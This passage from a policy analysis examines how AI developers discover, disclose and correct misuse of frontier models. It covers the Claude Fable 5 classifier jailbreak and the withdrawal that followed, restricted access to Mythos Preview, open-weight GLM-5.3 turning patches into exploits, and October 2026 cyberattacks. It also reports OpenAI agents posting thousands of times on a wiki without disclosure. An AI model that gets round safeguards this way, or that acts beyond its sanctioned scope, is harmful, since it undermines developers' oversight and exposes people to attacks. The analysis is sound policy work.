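Developers also choose which incidents to disclose. In early September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The posts had stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that employees had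 probably noticed the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI knew long before the public did. The case would be missing from any list of incidents if the researchers had not reconstructed the deleted pages.

The largest gap in this evidence is on misuse by customers, which matters most for the value of corrections. None of the three incidents in the table involves such misuse, and GTG-1002 has no start date from which to measure a delay. The time a developer took to notice problems in its own test environment is weak evidence of how soon it would notice a criminal with a paid account.

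### Data that would narrow the answer

Public records of incidents often contain too few dates for researchers to calculate delays properly. The AI Incident Database, for instance, lists the Medicare case under 18 June and gives no date of discovery. Researchers would need the dates of the model's release, the first harmful act, the first warning sign, the developer's discovery and the correction. They would also need to know who discovered the problem, because it is not always the developer. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that its models had reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests.

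Developers probably have many of these dates already. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and security reports, links a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse to 37 group labels like GTG-1002 (Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists them). If Anthropic published the dates of each group's first harmful request and its detection, outsiders could see for the first time how long it takes to catch customers who misuse a closed model.

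Those would still be only the groups that Anthropic caught. To learn about the others, a developer could have a trusted team imitate criminals on ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who look for misuse. If the team ran 50 campaigns and the staff found 30 within four months, the shorter estimate of how long open models take to catch up, the developer would know that it misses about 40 per cent of campaigns of that kind for at least that long. The result would depend on how realistic the imitation was, but it would include campaigns that the staff missed, which incident reports cannot.

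Two independent searches of the same records would help as well. If one search finds n₁ incidents, another finds n₂, and m incidents appear in both, the total is roughly

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one search finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 30. Together the searches have found 25 different incidents, so about five remain undetected. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same hard-to-detect incidents, which is likely when they use similar tools.

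Researchers should also group incidents by the month when the act occurred, and developers should keep searching each month's records for at least a year so that incidents discovered late are counted. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and Information Age reports that OpenAI would welcome it. Such a rule would make it harder to keep an episode like DSEwiki quiet, but companies could still report only the incidents they had found.

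The most important figure is the share of harm, rather than of incidents, that occurs before the developer finds out. A developer might catch nine small frauds within a week, but take eight months to discover an espionage campaign that did most of the damage. Its median delay would be at most a week, yet open-weight models would have caught up before it discovered the campaign.

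## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn

Amazon's researchers took at most two days to find a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and a day later nobody could use the model. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, describes Mythos 5 as the same model without the safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone could use Fable 5, but only a small group that already had access to Mythos Preview could use Mythos 5.

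| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control order from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
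| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for all users |

That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. His log (Willison, 2026) shows that the model answered at 9:57 pm and was unavailable by 9:59. Anthropic therefore took a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived to withdraw the model. By its own account, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

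### The alleged danger

Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, says the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic had seen, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

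Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from 30 June, adds to the first statement that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

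Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model. If Anthropic's test is right, open models had already matched everything in Amazon's report before Fable 5 came out, so withdrawing Fable 5 could not have made those abilities unavailable. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

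The government may have worried more about what else the researchers could have reached than about what they obtained. Only Fable 5's filters kept the public from using the hacking ability of Mythos 5. No open-weight model had that ability in June. Anthropic expected somebody eventually to find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. A small flaw in the filters could reasonably alarm someone who expected larger ones to follow, even if it had not yet exposed anything dangerous. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing.

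### Who decided

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, and there are conflicting accounts of the hours before it. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had received a 90-minute ultimatum and no details of the threat. In both accounts, Anthropic did not withdraw the model voluntarily.

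Amazon's warning also came when trust was already low. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos after the government approved a list of 111. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause.

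Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that no review by other departments had taken place or was required. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's view of the safeguards seems unlikely to have been the main reason for the order.

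The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even in the United States or as an Anthropic employee. It did not tell Anthropic to shut Fable 5 down, and Americans could have gone on using both models. Anthropic cut everyone off because it had no reliable way to check nationality, which illustrates how developers that know less about their users have to make less targeted corrections.

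The order's legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. The order also treated sending a prompt to a model as receiving an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the same bureau had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

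Commerce could reply that access amounts to handing over the technology, because users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable form as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

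The dispute matters for closed models generally. Their weights never leave the developer, which makes the models easy to withdraw but also makes it doubtful whether export law lets a government order the withdrawal.

### What had changed when access resumed

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed a list of approved organisations to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter kept Fable 5 barred and reserved his right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the aim was to control who used the capability, since the government could vet a list of infrastructure operators but not the general public.

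Four days later, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic accepted this in order to block behaviour it considered routine defensive work.

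Anthropic also made promises about future models:

- Government testers would get earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would give the government computing power and staff for joint research.
- It would watch the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock.

None of these changes removed the hacking ability from the model itself. The repair was a better filter, which is the mildest kind of correction, even though it followed a withdrawal, the most severe kind. It is unclear whether Anthropic had to keep the model offline for 18 days to fix the filter, or whether most of that time was spent on negotiation. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had already reached an impasse by 16 June.

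### Whether users switched to other models

GLM-5.2 was released during the suspension. Sources give its release date as either 13 June or 16 June. The later date is better to use because AISI used it when testing the model and calculating how far the model trailed. Either way, users who had lost Fable 5 could download a new open-weight model within four days.

The timing drew much comment. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2 had "rocked the internet" and impressed prominent people in Silicon Valley. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might gradually move to models from their own countries. Neither article gives figures for how many people switched, and enthusiasm for GLM-5.2 is not evidence that its users came from Fable 5.

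Some firmer evidence concerns what customers were offered and what they did:

- Willison's log records the error message that replaced Fable 5, which told users to switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so the easiest substitute was another closed model from the same company.
- The customer with Canadian employees went to court to get Fable 5 back. That suggests it did not consider the alternatives good enough, though companies also sue for other reasons.
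- The security company Hacktron named export restrictions as a reason to want open models, but it does not say that it replaced Fable 5 with one.

Anthropic's finances provide little more evidence. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic warns that similar government actions could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warns of material revenue losses, but in connection with a federal ban on its models and its dispute with the Pentagon, not with Fable 5.

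Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls this growth slow by the company's standards and mostly blames the quality of its recent models compared with rivals'. The third quarter began on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, so its revenue could reflect the loss of customers who left for good, but not of those who used something else for 18 days and came back.

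FutureSearch forecast the financial damage rather than counting customers. After the controls ended, it expected half to three quarters of the damage in its pessimistic scenarios to disappear.

Records from services that sell many developers' models through one account would be much better evidence. Researchers could take customers who had used Fable 5 before 12 June, see which models they used over the next 18 days, and check how many returned to it in July. They would also need a comparison group of customers who had never used Fable 5, because many people try a new model such as GLM-5.2 out of curiosity.

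Even those records would mostly cover honest customers. To estimate s, the share of misuse that stops for good when a closed model is withdrawn, researchers would have to know which accounts belonged to misusers. Anthropic could identify some of them in its own logs but could not see whether they moved to an open-weight model on a private machine.

### An imperfect test of a safety withdrawal

The case shows that a developer can take a very widely used closed model offline worldwide in an evening and put it back weeks later. Anthropic resisted because it considered the withdrawal unjustified, not because of any technical difficulty. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses could have built on it. O'Brien and colleagues expect more hesitation about withdrawing a model once many businesses have built on it.

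Anthropic learned of the bypass in Fable 5 unusually quickly because an outside company, Amazon, was testing the model for weaknesses and reported it. Amazon had good reason to do so, since it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models. A criminal who found the same bypass would have kept it secret.

The case is much weaker evidence about withdrawing a capability that open models already supply. GLM-5.2 matched only older closed models at hacking, so people who switched to it did not regain the hacking ability that made Fable 5 alarming. The comparison with other closed models is less clear. While Mythos 5 was restricted, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, to be more capable and less likely to refuse requests. Axios reports that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

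The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI did so, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A government can thus hold back several closed models at once, which a single developer cannot do. The US government had no such influence over Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 as planned.

How much harm the suspension prevented is unknown. By the formula used earlier, 18 days without misuse of a model prevents at most 0.6 months of harm. The true figure could be close to zero, because Anthropic said nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Defenders also lost a tool. The order covered Mythos 5 as well, although its users already had the abilities that the Fable 5 jailbreak might have exposed. They could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said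 its other models were unaffected.

The order also differed from a safety withdrawal in whom it covered. It was designed to keep a capability from foreigners, and it let every American continue to use Fable 5. That would have made little sense if the concern had been that anybody might misuse the model.

### Whether rivals' releases weaken the will to correct

On the night of the order, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things. The second argument applies more widely as open models improve, because they can do more of the things that might otherwise lead a developer to consider withdrawing a closed model.

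Anthropic has since proposed using a similar comparison to decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak. It and other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a severity scale with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if weaker AI models can already do as much. One that unlocked skilled attacks on browsers would have scored high on this criterion in June 2026. The same jailbreak of the same model would have scored lower after GLM-5.3's release in August.

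Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding which of ten to fix first. It becomes a problem if a low score is used as a reason not to fix a jailbreak at all. Anthropic fixed Amazon's bypass even though it thought every other model could do the same, but it was trying to get its models back on sale at the time. The fix is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic would do without government pressure.

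Two companies' safety policies also take competitors into account. Both mainly cover the safeguards a company needs before it develops or releases a model, but the same reasoning could apply to correcting a model afterwards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

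Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations, including those on weight security, even if other companies don't. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus similarly, as showing that Anthropic is willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

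An example shows why a developer might want such clauses. Suppose three closed models have the same dangerous capability, and each enables ten units of harm a month. If one is withdrawn, a fifth of its misuse stops for good and the rest moves evenly to the other two.

| | Harm prevented per month, no open-weight equivalent | Harm prevented per month, once there is one |
|---|---|---|
| First developer withdraws | 2.0 | 2.0 |
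| Second developer withdraws | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Third developer withdraws | 25.2 | 5.0 |
| Total | 30.0 | 9.8 |

*An invented example. In the last column, the open-weight model appears just before the third withdrawal.*

The first developer to withdraw its model loses its customers and prevents two of the 30 units of harm. Most misusers carry on with rivals' models, and revenue that might have paid for the developer's safety research goes to those rivals too. This is the argument for taking competitors into account. It is stronger once an open-weight model is available, because even a joint withdrawal then prevents only about a third of the harm.

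But the left-hand column also shows the flaw in this reasoning. If all three developers follow it, none withdraws its model and all 30 units of harm continue, although they could have prevented all of it by withdrawing together. Each can truthfully point to the next developer's model. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If officials had objected to GPT-5.5, OpenAI could have pointed to Kimi K2.7 on the same evidence, and Moonshot could not have withdrawn that model because it had already published the weights.

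OpenAI's conditions limit this somewhat. A company that always stays more protective than its worst rival cannot become the worst itself, though its standard can still fall as the rival's does. The condition about overall risk is less useful, because one company's adjustment may add little risk even when several together add a lot.

It also matters who decides whether a rival's model is an adequate substitute. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models after the order, when it wanted a particular answer. CAISI already tests both open and closed models, so it could make the comparison independently. A developer could then cite a rival's model only for the specific capabilities on which tests had shown it to be equal. Under that rule, the abilities in Amazon's report would probably have qualified, but the Mythos-level hacking behind Fable 5's filters would not.

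Outside pressure can partly replace a developer's own willingness to act. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has ways to limit the spread of their models if they ignore the government's voluntary testing process. This threat removes the excuse that a rival will carry on regardless, but only if the rival is a closed American developer facing the same threat. Lutnick's order applied only to Anthropic, so in June the company had grounds to complain that it was bearing the burden alone.

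## What the months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 bought

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from the public after three days, but it never released Claude Mythos Preview to the public. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it offered access only through Project Glasswing, at first to about 50 organisations that would use it for defence. It limited access because, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. The partners could search their own software for flaws while most attackers had nothing as good. This is the best test so far of a preparation period, because its start and end dates are known and several people have counted the repairs.

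### How long defenders had

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and published the weights about two weeks later. The preparation period therefore lasted roughly 143 days, or 4.7 months.

Defenders had no firm date to work towards. Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, but "soon" could have meant three months or twelve. There were warnings over the summer. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) took it to mean that the agencies no longer thought anybody could keep these hacking abilities from attackers. Tests published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, then showed that Moonshot's Kimi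 K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June.

Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, using hacking tasks in controlled environments. A developer that focuses on one skill like this can catch up sooner than the trend in general ability would suggest, which leaves defenders less time to prepare.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview from the first day, so it had no misuse to discover and nothing to correct. D and C in the formula given earlier are both zero. If the lag is 4.7 months and a fifth of misuse stops for good, the restriction prevents 6.2 months' worth of harm in a year. The same restriction imposed at month 2.5 would prevent only 3.7 months' worth.

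The test is imperfect because attackers who got past OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5 may not have needed Mythos Preview, and the small group on Discord gained access to Mythos Preview itself.

### How close GLM-5.3 is to Mythos Preview

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 achieved 50 complete attacks on V8 in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview achieved 56. This difference is too small to show that either model is better. If each attempt were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least six about half the time by chance.

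Anthropic's other results are harder to compare. Besides the internal test on which GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent, Kumari describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to find previously unknown, exploitable flaws in a browser, wireless and graphics drivers, and software for network devices. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an attack from two publicly known Chrome flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

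Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that a rival's model is both powerful and unsafe, but the finding is also a little awkward for Anthropic because it makes Mythos look less exceptional.

Independent testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a large step for open models but has not caught up with the best closed ones. CAISI's assessment of 17 September called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's estimate that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before GLM-5.3's launch is mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the estimate fits Anthropic's result well. Epoch AI's wider cyber index gives a longer lag of six to seven months. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten simulated attacks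 in a separate assessment by Irregular, compared with three of 13 for GLM-5.3, though the tests were not identical.

Open models probably reached parity in building browser attacks on the day in late August when Z.ai published the weights. They may not have reached it yet in longer operations against a whole network.

The two models differ much more in their safeguards than in their abilities. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3's safeguards failed between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this result too, but other testers found something similar. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Epoch AI met no refusals when it used the model through more than one company to attack a browser.

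### How much defenders fixed

Anthropic announced in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By October, it had asked partners for their results, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches at more than 9,300 and notes that only 33 organisations supplied data.

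That is about seven patches for every 100 flaws. One patch can repair several flaws, so the share repaired may be higher. But if each patch repaired only one, over 70 per cent of the serious flaws would have remained open even with companies patching those first. The count is from early October, so it was probably lower in late August, when attackers got GLM-5.3.

The record for open-source software is more detailed, because Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it reports. The table combines Anthropic's figures with counts by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck.

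| Date of count | Findings | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 |
| Early November | 37,966 | 217 or 629 |

*Findings in open-source software from Anthropic's own scans, of all severities.*

Both November figures come from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, whereas Anthropic (2026) gives 629 on its dashboard. Anthropic may know of fixes it has not yet entered in the ledger. It said in May that it was probably undercounting, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

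By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of them. Reported flaws are a better base than all findings, because maintainers can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported. Critics have mostly used all findings, as Poireault (2026) does in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, and on that basis 217 fixes come to 0.6 per cent. That comparison is too harsh because it counts every candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it.

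The count nearest to GLM-5.3's release is from early September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists 2,096 flaws reported to maintainers and 202 fixed, about one in ten. The earlier example, in which defenders closed 350 of 1,000 flaws before open models caught up, was much too optimistic for volunteer-maintained software.

Checking the reported bugs takes up much of the time. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates by 22 May. About 91 per cent of those were real, though the firms may have received the most promising ones. The model's severity ratings were much less reliable. Among 27 flaws with a public identifier, it had rated eight as critical, but only one was still rated critical after independent scoring. A maintainer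 following the model's ranking would have spent time on less serious flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. In May it added that the industry normally gives maintainers 90 days before details become public, so many fixes were still to come. That defence was fair then but is weaker for September, when well over 90 days had passed since the first reports. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic released too little detail for outsiders to check its figures.

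Companies that repair their own code have done far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

Some of this work could be done without Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than twenty times the 97 open-source fixes recorded by the same date. For many defenders, having staff who could change the code probably mattered more than having the best model.

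All these figures count the fixes written, but they do not show how many computers were running the fixed software by August, which is what matters to an attacker.

### Why finding flaws faster can increase the danger for a while

A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and then attack computers that still run the old version. The time between publishing a fix and getting it to users is called the patch gap.

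The number of fixes that attackers can study before users have them is the number published per day multiplied by the days each takes to reach users. If a project publishes two fixes a day and users get them after ten days, attackers have 20 to study at any moment. If AI helps the project find and fix ten times as many flaws, they have 200, unless the project also cuts the wait to one day. Each flaw stops being a danger once users install its fix, but the extra danger continues for as long as the project publishes fixes at the higher rate without shortening the wait.

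In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a malicious page for the attacker to read a file on their computer.

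The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest successful one took 12 hours. Firefox now gets a new version every week. If attackers start the day a version comes out, they could have a working attack for five to six and a half days of each week, even against users who install every update immediately.

The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the target. That would put off many criminals, though one group could do the preparation and sell it to others. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

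GLM-5.3 failed to break into Chrome after Epoch AI spent about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. Anthropic's attack on Chrome cost only $20.40, but the researchers in that case gave the model public information about known flaws. People who put off updates are therefore exposed to much cheaper attacks than people who don't.

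Mozilla was one of the best-prepared defenders, but its users were still exposed in September and October. The spring repairs may have made the attacks more expensive, but nobody tested GLM-5.3 against a version of Firefox without them. Epoch AI makes no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Before GLM-5.3, few attackers could turn a fix into an attack during the patch gap, because doing so took considerable expertise or special access to a closed model. If defenders found a flaw and delivered the fix by late August, the patch gap came while the risk was low. Delivering the same fix in October gave far more people a chance to attack.

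Delaying fixes doesn't solve the problem either, because attackers with a good model can find the flaw themselves. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping a fix private until it is ready to install, then delivering it faster. Keeping it private is difficult for open-source projects, which do much of their work in public. Keeping the source code secret may not help for long, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from Windows programs without the source. Epoch AI has not tested open-weight models on this.

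### Black October

So many serious flaws and break-ins came to light in the second half of October 2026 that security specialists began to call the month "Black October". The name covers both, but Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a disclosed flaw does not mean an attack has taken place, and that a rise in disclosures does not show an equal rise in successful attacks.

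The biggest disclosure concerned PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites whose language can be identified. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, the company Calif, using OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz, using its own, found a pair of critical flaws that could let an outsider take control of a server. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made one work.

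The repair went badly. Details leaked before a fix was ready, and OpenAI drew more attention to the flaws by announcing its part in finding them. According to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking*, the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of users trying to exploit them ten hours before the official announcement. The fix released on 21 October did not at first cover older versions of PHP, which volunteers had to help repair. Attempts to exploit the flaws rose into the millions, though Cloudflare's figures don't show how many succeeded. Many websites, including government ones, went offline as a precaution.

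The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes several of the other events. The table separates disclosures from attacks and shows what is known about AI's role in each.

| Event | Type | AI involvement |
|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Disclosure, then attempted attacks | Researchers used AI to find the flaws. No evidence on what the attackers used |
| Microsoft update for more than 1,400 flaws | Disclosure | Claude apparently helped find many of them |
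| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | Attack | Reuters reported that a criminal used AI agents |
| Campaign against hundreds of organisations | Attack | Microsoft said that a hacker used an AI tool called ARTEX |
| Refrigeration in French supermarkets | Attack | Suspected, with no public confirmation |
| Theft of $6.3 billion from the Binance exchange | Attack | Claimed, with little public evidence |
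| Tampering with AOMEI Backupper's update servers | Attack, April to July | None reported |

Researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working attacks on the type of refrigeration system the supermarkets use. This took 28 minutes and cost about $6. It shows that criminals could have used AI, but doesn't show that they did.

The evidence that AI was used in the Binance theft is weaker still. 444's *Annyi AI-alapú hackertámadás van, hogy Kanadában több állami honlapot is lekapcsolhatnak* (2026) lists the theft among attacks that used AI. Wilson (2026), in *What happened in Black October?*, reports only that many people blame the North Korean group TraderTraitor. North Korean hackers were stealing cryptocurrency long before these models existed, so their involvement would not by itself show that AI was used.

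The AOMEI case became public in October, but the attackers were active between April and July. GLM-5.3 can't have helped them, because its weights were not yet available. Some of the attacks people heard about in Black October had therefore happened months earlier.

No one seems to have publicly tied a particular October attack to GLM-5.3. Wilson partly blames open-weight models from China, citing the commentator Noah Smith's argument that people can now commit cybercrimes without knowing how to code. This may well be true, and the timing fits, since the PHP announcement came about seven weeks after Z.ai published the weights. But the researchers found the PHP flaws with other models, and the disclosure would probably have caused the same rush without GLM-5.3.

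The attacks continued after October. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that hackers were highly likely to use AI over the next two years for faster and larger attacks on critical infrastructure. On 1 December, 444 reported that Canada had detected AI-assisted attacks and might temporarily take several government websites offline. Canada's cybersecurity agency said that the flaws and methods were old, and that AI was helping attackers find and use them faster. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) had predicted this kind of attack in April, expecting people to exploit more known but unpatched flaws.

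### What each view can claim

Supporters of control can say that Anthropic's restriction kept most attackers away from Mythos Preview for almost five months, as far as anyone knows. VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly listed flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Defenders also seem to have found the PHP flaws before attackers did, using models that their developers still controlled. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme led the team that wrote the fixes.

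Early repairs may explain why attackers exploited only two of the 442 flaws, but it may also be that few of the flaws were useful to attackers in the first place. Attackers exploit only a small share of all published flaws, and some of the 442 were less serious than Anthropic's model had estimated.

The PHP case also counts partly against control. The flaws were in software that most of the web depends on, and they were still open seven weeks after the preparation period ended. Restricting Mythos Preview to chosen partners may have reduced the chance that someone would find them earlier. In October, about six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic widened access to its strongest models by letting incident responders, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws apply. By then, attackers could use a comparable model without Anthropic's permission.

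Toner's argument that control only gains time fits the record better. The restriction gave defenders time until GLM-5.3 arrived, and the result depended on what they had repaired by then. But time was not the main shortage. Maintainers fixed about 40 of the flaws Anthropic reported each month up to early September, or about 90 a month up to November by the higher count. At 90 a month, the reported flaws still open in November would take around four years to repair. If GLM-5.3 had arrived six months later, maintainers would have fixed perhaps 240 to 540 more, out of thousands. More people to check reports and write patches might have helped more than a longer delay.

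UNN reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman no longer expects people to fix all the bugs, and that Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, thinks there will not be time to patch critical infrastructure. Both companies sell tools for finding and fixing flaws, so they have a reason to stress the urgency, but the repair figures support their pessimism.

Those who think fast catch-up does little damage can point to the lack of any confirmed disaster caused by GLM-5.3. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told reporters that AI had not come up with new attack paths or exploits, and the Canadian agency holds a similar view. AI has made attacks faster and more persistent, which good ordinary security can partly counter. The worst week of October also began with disclosures by researchers using other models, so keeping GLM-5.3's weights private would not have prevented it.

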